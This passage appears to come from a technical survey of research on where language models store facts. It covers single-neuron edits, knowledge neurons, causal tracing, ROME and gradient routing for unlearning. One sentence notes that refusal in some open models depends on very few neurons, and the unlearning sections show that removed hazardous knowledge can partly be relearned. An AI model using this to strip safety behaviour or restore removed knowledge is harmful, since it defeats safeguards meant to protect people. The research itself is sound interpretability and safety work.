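A late neuron can still be effective if its output weights directly raise or lower the logits of the relevant words, because its effect then doesn't depend on later layers. Fewer layers also remain to compensate for the change, although the final normalization always remains. The neuron that switches Llama's answer between a state and its capital is in layer 23 of 32. The neuron that Ahmad and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama 3 8B promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Giving it the activation from the opposite statement removed 53% of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

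Even so, the model still preferred the correct verdict on average after the swap, so one neuron can account for more than half of a preference without being enough to reverse it. The other three models also still preferred the correct verdict on average after Ahmad and colleagues swapped two neurons at once, which removed 54% to 57% of the preference.

Changing one neuron is more likely to be enough if that neuron switches between things the model can already do. Llama can already multiply, so the edit to its operator neuron only has to select multiplication. Liu found a layer 25 neuron in Qwen 3 4B that switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Liu also cites 2026 papers reporting that refusal depends on very few neurons in some open models.

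Attribution can miss such switches because it usually relies on the slope of the output at the neuron's normal activation. For an edit of strength t, the change in the output is roughly

αt + ½βt²

where α is the slope and β the curvature. If α is 0 and β is 2, an edit of strength 0.1 changes the output by only 0.01, but an edit of strength 1 changes it by 1. Among 61 neurons that Liu compared, the operator neuron had the lowest slope and the highest curvature. High curvature isn't a reliable sign of a switch, however. In a scan of 200 neurons, those with high curvature did nothing when edited alone.

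The third favorable case is a common concept with its own neuron, such as French in the smallest Pythia model. But changing a dedicated neuron isn't enough if the model has other ways to get the same information, as may be true of French in the largest Pythia model.

### A checklist before editing

1. Set the neuron to its average activation on text with and without the concept, and do the same for some random neurons. If the chosen neuron does no more damage than the random ones, the concept may be dense, or the neuron may be redundant, compensated for or unused.
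2. Compare the neuron's direct effect with the change in the logit. If the direct effect is large and the change is small, later layers are compensating.
3. Ablate the neuron together with other candidates. If the joint damage is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the neurons back each other up, and an edit has to include them all. If there is still no damage, the model probably doesn't use them for this task.
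4. Plot the neuron's activations on a wide variety of text, not just on the examples that activate it most. If other concepts produce activations in the same range, limiting the edit to that range won't protect them.
5. Increase the strength of the edit gradually in both directions, and read the full output at every step. If the text breaks down before the behavior changes, edit more neurons or a dense direction instead.
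6. At the strength that works, measure the loss on unrelated text.

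## Whether facts are stored in identifiable neurons

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. Someone who claims that the fact has a location could mean any of three things:

- **Layer:** the fact depends mainly on one layer or a narrow range of layers, though possibly on every neuron in them.
- **Set of neurons:** it depends on a small set of neurons, which stays the same however one words the question.
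- **One neuron:** a single neuron holds it, so editing that neuron changes this fact and no others.

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A fact stored in a single layer may involve all of that layer's neurons, and one stored in four neurons may be spread across four layers.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in small sets of neurons in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Their 27,738 facts cover 34 relations, such as "capital of" and "place of birth". Each relation has about nine wordings with a blank for BERT to fill in, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

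They scored every neuron at the position of the blank, using integrated gradients. If P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation w, and w̄ is its normal activation, then

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

They approximated the integral in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact value is P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.6 to 0.5, the neuron's score is 0.1.

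For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than 20% of the highest. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold for a large enough share of the wordings. This second step should remove neurons that detect a particular phrase, because other wordings don't contain that phrase.

This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Dai and colleagues had decided in advance to keep the average for each relation between 2 and 5. They started with neurons common to 70% of the wordings and moved this threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average fell in that range. The average therefore doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

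Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some knowledge neurons therefore seem to belong to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a particular fact. Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers.

### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. But a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.6 to 0.43, which may still leave the right answer as the most likely one. The suppression test is also partly circular, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of setting them to zero.

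A test on web text avoids this circularity. Dai and colleagues collected passages that mention both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages and 0.019 on passages selected only for mentioning the first part. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in any context would also pass this test. In the Ireland example, however, the neurons also responded to the relation, with an average activation of 5.8 for a sentence calling Dublin the capital of Ireland and 1.3 for one calling it an iconic destination.

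To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output weights of about four neurons. They subtracted the embedding t of the old answer and added eight times the embedding t′ of the new one:

w_i becomes w_i − t + 8t′

Editing the selected neurons put the new answer first in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did. The old answer lost first place in 48.5% of cases. So editing a few neurons can be enough to rewrite a fact, but about two thirds of the attempts failed.

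Erasing a whole relation was more selective. Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among facts about birthplaces. Perplexity rose by 107% on birthplaces and by 1% on other relations. Doing the same for places of work raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and by 10% on others.

### Tracing a fact to a range of layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested whether facts depend on particular layers. Their method, causal tracing, runs GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times:

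1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that it usually no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of the restored activations is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If noise lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.4, that vector has an indirect effect of 0.3.

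Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

In a second test, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so these layers must act through later MLPs. Freezing attention had no comparable effect.

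Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so their claim is about a range of layers. Their method, causal tracing, restores whole vectors, so it can't determine how many neurons in those layers matter.

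### Why ROME's edit is dense

Meng and colleagues then edited facts with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the output weights W of one MLP layer as a memory. The key is the neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name, and the value the memory returns is the MLP's output.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the neuron activations for "Space Needle" after various random openings, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights so that the key returns the new value:

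W becomes W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as required. ROME's formula changes the outputs for other keys less, measured by squared error, than any other change that achieves this.

The added matrix has the form u kᵀ, so the edit is rank-one. The output weights of neuron j change by Λ times entry j of C⁻¹k\*. Almost none of these entries will be exactly zero, because GPT-2's smooth nonlinearity rarely outputs zero and C⁻¹ mixes the neurons. The edit therefore changes the output weights of nearly all 6,400 neurons in a single layer, each along the same direction Λ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form to identify which layer someone has edited.

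Changing one neuron could also make the key return v\*. If neuron j has activation k_j for the Space Needle, adding (v\* − Wk\*)/k_j to its output weights is enough. But if its activation is 2 for the Space Needle and 1 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit also changes the output for the Eiffel Tower, by half as much. ROME avoids much of this interference by spreading the change over many neurons, whose contributions largely cancel on other text.

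ROME finds a good way to write a new association regardless of how the old one was stored, so a dense edit doesn't prove that the original fact was dense. The edit also needn't be spread evenly across neurons. If one neuron were active only for the Space Needle, it would rarely be active in Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ would put most of the change on that neuron.

### ROME and knowledge neurons on the same benchmark

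Meng and colleagues compared the methods on *CounterFact*, a dataset of false statements to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true ones. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. It should also work when the prompt is reworded and leave similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that changes the Space Needle's location shouldn't change where the model places other Seattle landmarks. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three results. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

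| Edit | Original prompt | Other wordings | Similar subjects unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than doing nothing, while ROME succeeded on all three tests. But the methods differ in more than the number of neurons they edit. ROME optimizes a new output vector for each fact, whereas the neuron method adds a multiple of a word's embedding. Dai and colleagues had also developed their method on BERT, which works differently from GPT-2. A fairer comparison would test ROME against a sparse edit with an optimized output vector.

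ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. This matches the average results of causal tracing, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes that tracing predicts where an edit will succeed.

### Grammar has "knowledge neurons" too

If the search for knowledge neurons finds where a model stores facts, it shouldn't work equally well for things that aren't facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether "this", "that", "these" or "those" agrees with the following noun, as in "those horses" and "that horses".

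In BERT, the search found the same neuron for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and a second neuron for every pairing with "these" or "those". It found neither neuron for pairings of the opposite grammatical number. Both were in the top layers, where the search also finds neurons for facts. The similarity of the scores across prompts, which doesn't depend on thresholds, was in the same range for grammar as for facts.

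Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely before a noun, and most singular words more likely. It also affected words that have no grammatical number. For instance, "scattered" became less likely, although "scattered rioting" is correct English. Niu and colleagues suggest this happens because "scattered" usually comes before plural nouns. If so, the neuron would be tracking which words tend to appear together rather than a grammatical rule.

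These shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. In the most affected of four agreement tests, zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation of two other models, in which between 1.7% and 47.9% of knowledge neuron edits to facts succeeded.

ROME edits were far more reliable but didn't carry over to closely related statements. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

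This conclusion partly depends on what counts as knowledge. A model could store a one-way association from "Canada" to "Ottawa" in a definite place, even if it stores the association from "Ottawa" to "Canada" separately. Meng and colleagues had already reported that the two directions need separate edits. Finding neurons for grammar shows that the search isn't specific to facts, since a search that adjusts its threshold until it returns two to five neurons will also return them for many other things. This doesn't count against localization in general, because Arora and colleagues later found small circuits for subject-verb agreement.

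### The same fact in other words

Dai and colleagues assumed that a fact keeps the same neurons when the wording changes, and discarded any neuron that didn't fit. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on 27,610 facts. They searched for neurons separately for each wording and calculated

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

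They counted a fact as inconsistent if this ratio was below 0.1. That is a low bar. Suppose a fact has five wordings with four neurons each. If two neurons each appear for two wordings and the other 16 for only one, the ratio is 2/18 = 0.11 and the fact passes. Many facts still failed:

| Model | Inconsistent with all three search methods |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% |

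Facts that passed didn't have stable neurons either, with average ratios of only 0.16 to 0.25. The failure rate was higher in the newer models, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and searching among more neurons may also be noisier. Using three search methods only partly addresses this noise, because all three are versions of integrated gradients.

Editing gave evidence that doesn't depend on comparing lists of neurons. In Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact. This erased the answer to that wording in 34% of cases, but the answer to other wordings in only 4%. For consistent facts, the rates were 28% and 30%.

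Zeroing the neurons for all wordings of a fact together raised the success rate on other wordings of inconsistent facts from 4% to 40%. But it also lowered the score on unrelated questions from 90% to 50% and doubled perplexity. Erasing whole neurons had similar weaknesses in the FeatureErase experiments on Gemma 2.

A better selection rule avoided much of the damage. Chen and colleagues favored neurons with high scores across all wordings and penalized those whose scores varied:

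selection score = 0.7 × mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

After these neurons were erased, the model scored 88% on unrelated questions and its perplexity rose by 9%. The erasure worked on 30% of other wordings, so different wordings must share some important neurons, even for facts that failed the consistency test. Still, none of these edits erased more than 40% of answers in Llama 3 8B.

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects which neurons respond, a view they call query localization. When they reduced the strongest attention scores, the activations of the question's knowledge neurons fell considerably, while those of other neurons hardly changed. If so, the neurons identified for "The capital of Ireland is" might not help someone change the answer to "Which city is Ireland governed from?"

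### Duplicate neurons and added contributions

Several neurons may also encode the same fact redundantly. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls these degenerate knowledge neurons. The original search can miss them. If zeroing either of two duplicates alone changes nothing, as in the earlier example of French text, both score zero even though they are the two neurons that matter most.

Even when a fact isn't duplicated, several parts of a model can each contribute to the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several different, independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. For example, one mechanism could raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum while another raises the scores of country names. Both would raise the score of "Italy", so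 it could come out highest even if neither mechanism alone identified it. No single place would then hold the complete fact, and an edit to one mechanism might weaken the answer without changing it.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

The most detailed attempt to explain a factual lookup neuron by neuron is *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They first narrowed the lookup to MLP layers 2 to 6, which together have about 51,000 neurons. These layers receive a sum of vectors for the first name and the surname, and they output a direction in the residual stream that represents the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, this reduced model gave the correct sport 86% of the time.

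Adding separate contributions from an athlete's first and last names isn't enough to determine the sport. If a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is such a sum, its inputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same total as its inputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If such a neuron responds to both basketball players, it must also respond to at least one of the invented names. So some part of the model has to detect particular combinations of first and last names.

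A single neuron could do this. For example, ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is 1 if both names are present and 0 if only one is. The researchers tested whether the model has many such neurons, each of which recognizes some athletes and supplies everything the model knows about them. Three results contradicted this:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model much worse, so later layers use intermediate results from earlier ones.
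- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. Only the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic Games showed a moderate correlation.
- The neurons that pass the sport on to later layers mostly didn't combine the names themselves. In the median case, a neuron's own nonlinearity accounted for only about 23% of its response to the combination. The rest came from earlier layers.

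The second result rules out a single set of "Michael Jordan" neurons that stores everything about him, but each fact could still be stored in its own set.

The researchers' other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each full name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and later layers then look up the sport. The strict form of this hypothesis also failed. The sport shouldn't be readable during the scrambling stage, but a linear probe could read it increasingly well from one layer to the next, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. A looser version, in which the two stages overlap, fits the results but is very hard to disprove. The researchers thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

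One meaningful neuron was found, in layer 5. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and its activation separated the two groups with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixing the neuron at its average activation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The model therefore still usually got the sport right without it. Part of the neuron's role was to strengthen information about baseball that earlier layers had already computed. It also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

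This neuron encodes a category that many athletes belong to, so editing it can't change one player's sport without affecting others. Similarly, editing the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that switches answers between a state and its capital can't change the answer for one state without affecting others. Both neurons are influential, but neither stores an individual fact.

### Tests on two-step questions

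The strongest evidence that newer models store facts in small sets of neurons comes from questions that combine two facts. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses questions such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and then who chairs General Motors. The researchers found the knowledge neurons for each fact with separate one-step questions, then zeroed those neurons while the model answered the combined question. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

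| Neurons set to zero | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Second fact | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Both facts | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Same number of random neurons | 9% | 26% | 4% |

Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31% to 38% of the wrong answers, compared with 1% to 18% for random neurons. These results are evidence against the strongest version of query localization, in which knowledge neurons depend entirely on the wording of a question. If that version were true, neurons identified with one-step questions shouldn't affect answers to two-step questions this much.

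However, random neurons are a weak comparison, because the chosen neurons may help with any question about companies or with naming people in general. Zeroing them would then break many other answers too. Zeroing the knowledge neurons of unrelated facts would be a better control, because it would show whether the damage is specific to the fact being tested.

### Are definitions more localized than associations?

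Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, suggests that the answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Bahador trained GPT-2 further on 9,958 medical abstracts about epilepsy. In a run with a wrong answer, Bahador then replaced the activations of one layer with those from a run with the right answer and measured

recovery = (patched − wrong) / (right − wrong)

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer. Replacing the final output layer restored 100% of the preference for the correct definition of an abbreviation. Replacing an early MLP layer restored a reported 56% for a question about what a type of brain activity is associated with. Bahador concludes that definitions are localized and associations distributed.

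The experiment doesn't support this contrast. Nothing comes after the final layer, so replacing its output necessarily restores the preference for any question. Bahador also tested the two kinds of question at different layers, and the detailed examples use only one question of each kind. Two of the reported percentages are also wrong. With the reported values of −0.34, 0.43 and 0.76, the formula gives 0.77/1.10 = 70%, not 56%. The 13.6% reported as recovery in another result is the share that the patch did not recover, so the recovery was about 86%.

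### Building a layer that stores facts

Most of this research starts with a trained model and looks for the facts stored in it. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead construct MLPs that map given keys to given values. They motivate this approach by noting that it is still unclear how language models store facts. Their construction can show how an MLP could store many facts, but finding out whether training arrives at the same solution requires experiments on trained models.

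## Whether finding where knowledge sits tells us where to edit

Many editing methods first locate a fact and then change the weights at that location. ROME, for example, edits a middle layer because causal tracing found the largest average effects there. This assumes that the best place to write a new answer is the place that matters most for the old one, which has to be tested separately.

### Tracing scores and edit success, fact by fact

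Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared them for each fact separately. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 *CounterFact* statements that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to write a false answer at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by

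rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

Facts with stronger tracing effects in a layer were generally no easier to edit there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Editors of GPT-J usually change layers 4 to 9, and this worked even for the many facts whose largest tracing effects were elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

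The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer may simply come from edits working badly at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with reworded prompts, similar subjects, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL.

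They also tried four other editing tasks, in case writing a false answer was the wrong match for tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

| Task | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely |
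| Fact forcing | make "Spain" more likely while noise hides the subject |

Across these tasks and four editing methods, causal tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It helped most with fact forcing, which is almost the same experiment as tracing, since both restore the right answer when the prompt is noisy. It helped less with erasure, which is more surprising, because erasing a fact would seem to depend on knowing where it is.

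### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Causal tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an old answer, while ROME finds a weight change that is enough to produce a new one. Both can succeed at different layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the logits of "Seattle" and "Paris" are otherwise equal, and layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to "Seattle". If an edit at layer 22 adds 9 to "Paris", its logit ends up 5 higher and the model answers "Paris", even though layers 16 to 20 still retrieve "Seattle" as before.

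An edit before the retrieval can also work, because ROME's search for a new output vector takes the later layers into account. If those layers push the output toward "Seattle", the search continues until the new vector outweighs their effect or changes what they retrieve.

Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of override as an explanation but didn't test it. Their hypothesis is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this hypothesis puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

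### Edits that are harder to undo

If an edit only overrides the old answer, that answer should still be somewhere in the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for these leftover answers in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They distinguished between looking up a fact, which happens in the MLP layers, and extracting it, when other components turn it into an answer. They suspected that methods like causal tracing mostly find the extraction stage because they measure only the effect on the output.

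One of their tasks was to change which sport the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear probes for the sport on every layer and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned either these MLPs or the components selected by causal tracing, keeping the number of trainable weights equal. The loss also penalized changes in the model's outputs on other athletes and on ordinary text.

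Three tests favored the lookup layers:

- **Multiple choice.** With the question in this new format, edits to the lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.
- **Probes.** After edits based on causal tracing, probes on early layers could still read the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. The original sport was least readable after edits to the lookup layers.
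- **Relearning.** Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This brought back up to 63% of the old answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

The retraining data didn't contain the answers for the athletes in the test, so most of the recovered knowledge must have survived the edit.

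The probe result is partly to be expected, because Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose the lookup layers. The relearning result comes from only one task. When they changed the sport of every player of one sport to golf, the old answers were easy to relearn wherever they had edited. Facts from *CounterFact* were hard to relearn wherever they had edited, though editing the lookup layers again gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and reworded prompts. They also edited whole MLPs, so their results don't show that facts have their own neurons.

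These findings are consistent with the earlier result. Guo and colleagues also found that editing the locations that causal tracing identified was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The location of an edit hardly matters if the goal is to make a new answer more probable on a given prompt, but it can matter a lot if the goal is to remove the old answer.

### Looking for memorized text

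Judging a localization method by its edits confuses how well it finds the location with how well the edit works. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, separated the two by planting information at known locations. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of neurons across all layers and fine-tuned only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether localization methods could find those neurons.

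Chang and colleagues' other benchmark uses passages that a model memorized during its original training, and nobody knows where the model stores them. For each passage, a localization method selects a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer, and they set those neurons to zero. The model should then fail to reproduce that passage but still reproduce other memorized passages.

The five methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, which suggests that ablation is a reasonable test when the true location is unknown. The best method, Hard Concrete, comes from research on pruning, which removes unnecessary parts of a network. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia 6.9B (about 2,600) made the model forget 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average. However, every method had trouble erasing one passage without damaging others, so the neurons they found weren't specific to a single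 passage.

Each randomly chosen set of neurons could store a newly planted sentence, so being able to write something into a set of neurons is no evidence that the set was special beforehand.

### Edits that work in many places

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, edited much larger groups of neurons than the four or so in the original knowledge neuron experiments. They calculated attribution scores in every layer and fine-tuned only the weights of the highest-scoring neurons, about 1% of the model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that is around 70 million weights. The table compares their method with ROME on Llama 2 7B Chat.

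| Dataset | Method | Edit succeeds | Carries over to other questions | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts from Wikidata | ROME | 83% | 39% | 65% |
| | Neuron ensemble | 99% | 54% | 65% |
| ZsRE (question answering) | ROME | 97% | 52% | 27% |
| | Neuron ensemble | 98% | 58% | 77% |
| Recent facts from Wikidata | ROME | 85% | 37% | 66% |
| | Neuron ensemble | 99% | 63% | 38% |

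Li and colleagues then restricted the edits to one type of weight matrix at a time, in both the MLP and attention layers. Edits succeeded at high rates across many layers and modules. The MLP's output weights were best overall, while its input weights and attention's query weights were better for preserving unrelated answers. They conclude that knowledge storage is more complex and distributed than earlier work had assumed.

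Another result suggests that the exact location matters little. When Li and colleagues selected neurons using only 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset, editing worked about as well as with all the facts and preserved unrelated answers better. They take this to mean that similar facts are stored in similar locations. It could also mean that many different sets of weights would work. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights would help distinguish these explanations, but none of their five comparison methods does this.

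### Training that decides the location in advance

Researchers can also choose a location before training and force the model to learn a topic there. This provides a control case, because the location is known. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how a layer's activations a pass on gradients, the signals that update the weights:

output = m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

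The mask m contains a 0 or 1 for each neuron, and stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks gradients. The output is always a, so the mask doesn't change what the model computes. But if m is 1 for 80 neurons and 0 for the rest, gradients pass through only those 80. Using a different mask for each topic sends each topic's gradients through different neurons.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single residual coordinate in layers 6 to 18. Words they hadn't routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became aligned with this coordinate. Adding a number to the coordinate steered the model towards text about California. One coordinate can therefore be enough to control a concept if training puts the concept there.

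The researchers call the spread to related words absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about a topic, it also helps predict related text. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest is less likely to learn the same thing. Absorption is useful for removing dangerous knowledge because nobody can label every relevant document. In a small model trained on children's stories, when some forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed knowledge about forests better than leaving the labeled ones out of training. But the model also got worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

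Cloud and colleagues ran a larger test on virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons was not selective by itself, since it raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). They then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology texts. After that, the loss on virology was still 0.18 higher than before deletion (20% higher perplexity), but the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher (3% higher perplexity). Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

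*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a more serious problem with a similar method, which sends repeated texts to one group of neurons and all other texts to another. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before anyone deleted neurons. As training went on, deleting the memorization neurons hurt performance on new text more and more. The remaining neurons had probably come to rely on the ones meant to be removable.

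Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, guard against this by making the model practice without the removable part. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved weights when the model runs | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | active | reserved weights only |
| Labeled as other topics | set to zero | all other weights |
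| Unlabeled | active | all weights |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They tested the method by removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At the same loss on other topics, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the articles that a classifier had labeled as biology, and worse even than models trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Reaching a given loss on general topics took about 6% more computation.

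Deleting the reserved weights was also about as hard to reverse as leaving the subject out of training. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biology until its loss returned to the baseline. The model with the deleted weights needed 92 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without articles on related subjects as well needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, which removes knowledge from a finished model by disrupting its internal representations, needed 13 million.

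In a separate test with two languages, less of the target language leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If this trend continues, the method would work better in larger models, but Shilov and colleagues tested only models far smaller than those in use today.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. It starts with a trained model and freezes everything except the routers and the experts they choose from. Hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts. On general text, the router can't select this group, so the model has to process that text with only the other experts. The method relies on the original experts gradually losing their hazardous knowledge, whereas routing from the start of training is meant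 to keep the rest of the network from learning it.

These methods work because training confines each topic almost entirely to weights chosen in advance. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and even weight-sparse training, which produces small circuits, doesn't specify beforehand which weights will hold which topic.

### Implied facts and further training

If an edit replaces a fact, the facts that follow from it should change too. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris should also change its country to France. RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, tests such consequences. *SUIT* (2025) gives results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. It compares its own method with MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged.

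| Question about | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same subject under another name | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| A further fact about the new answer (Space Needle, Paris, France) | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| The new answer, starting from a different subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |

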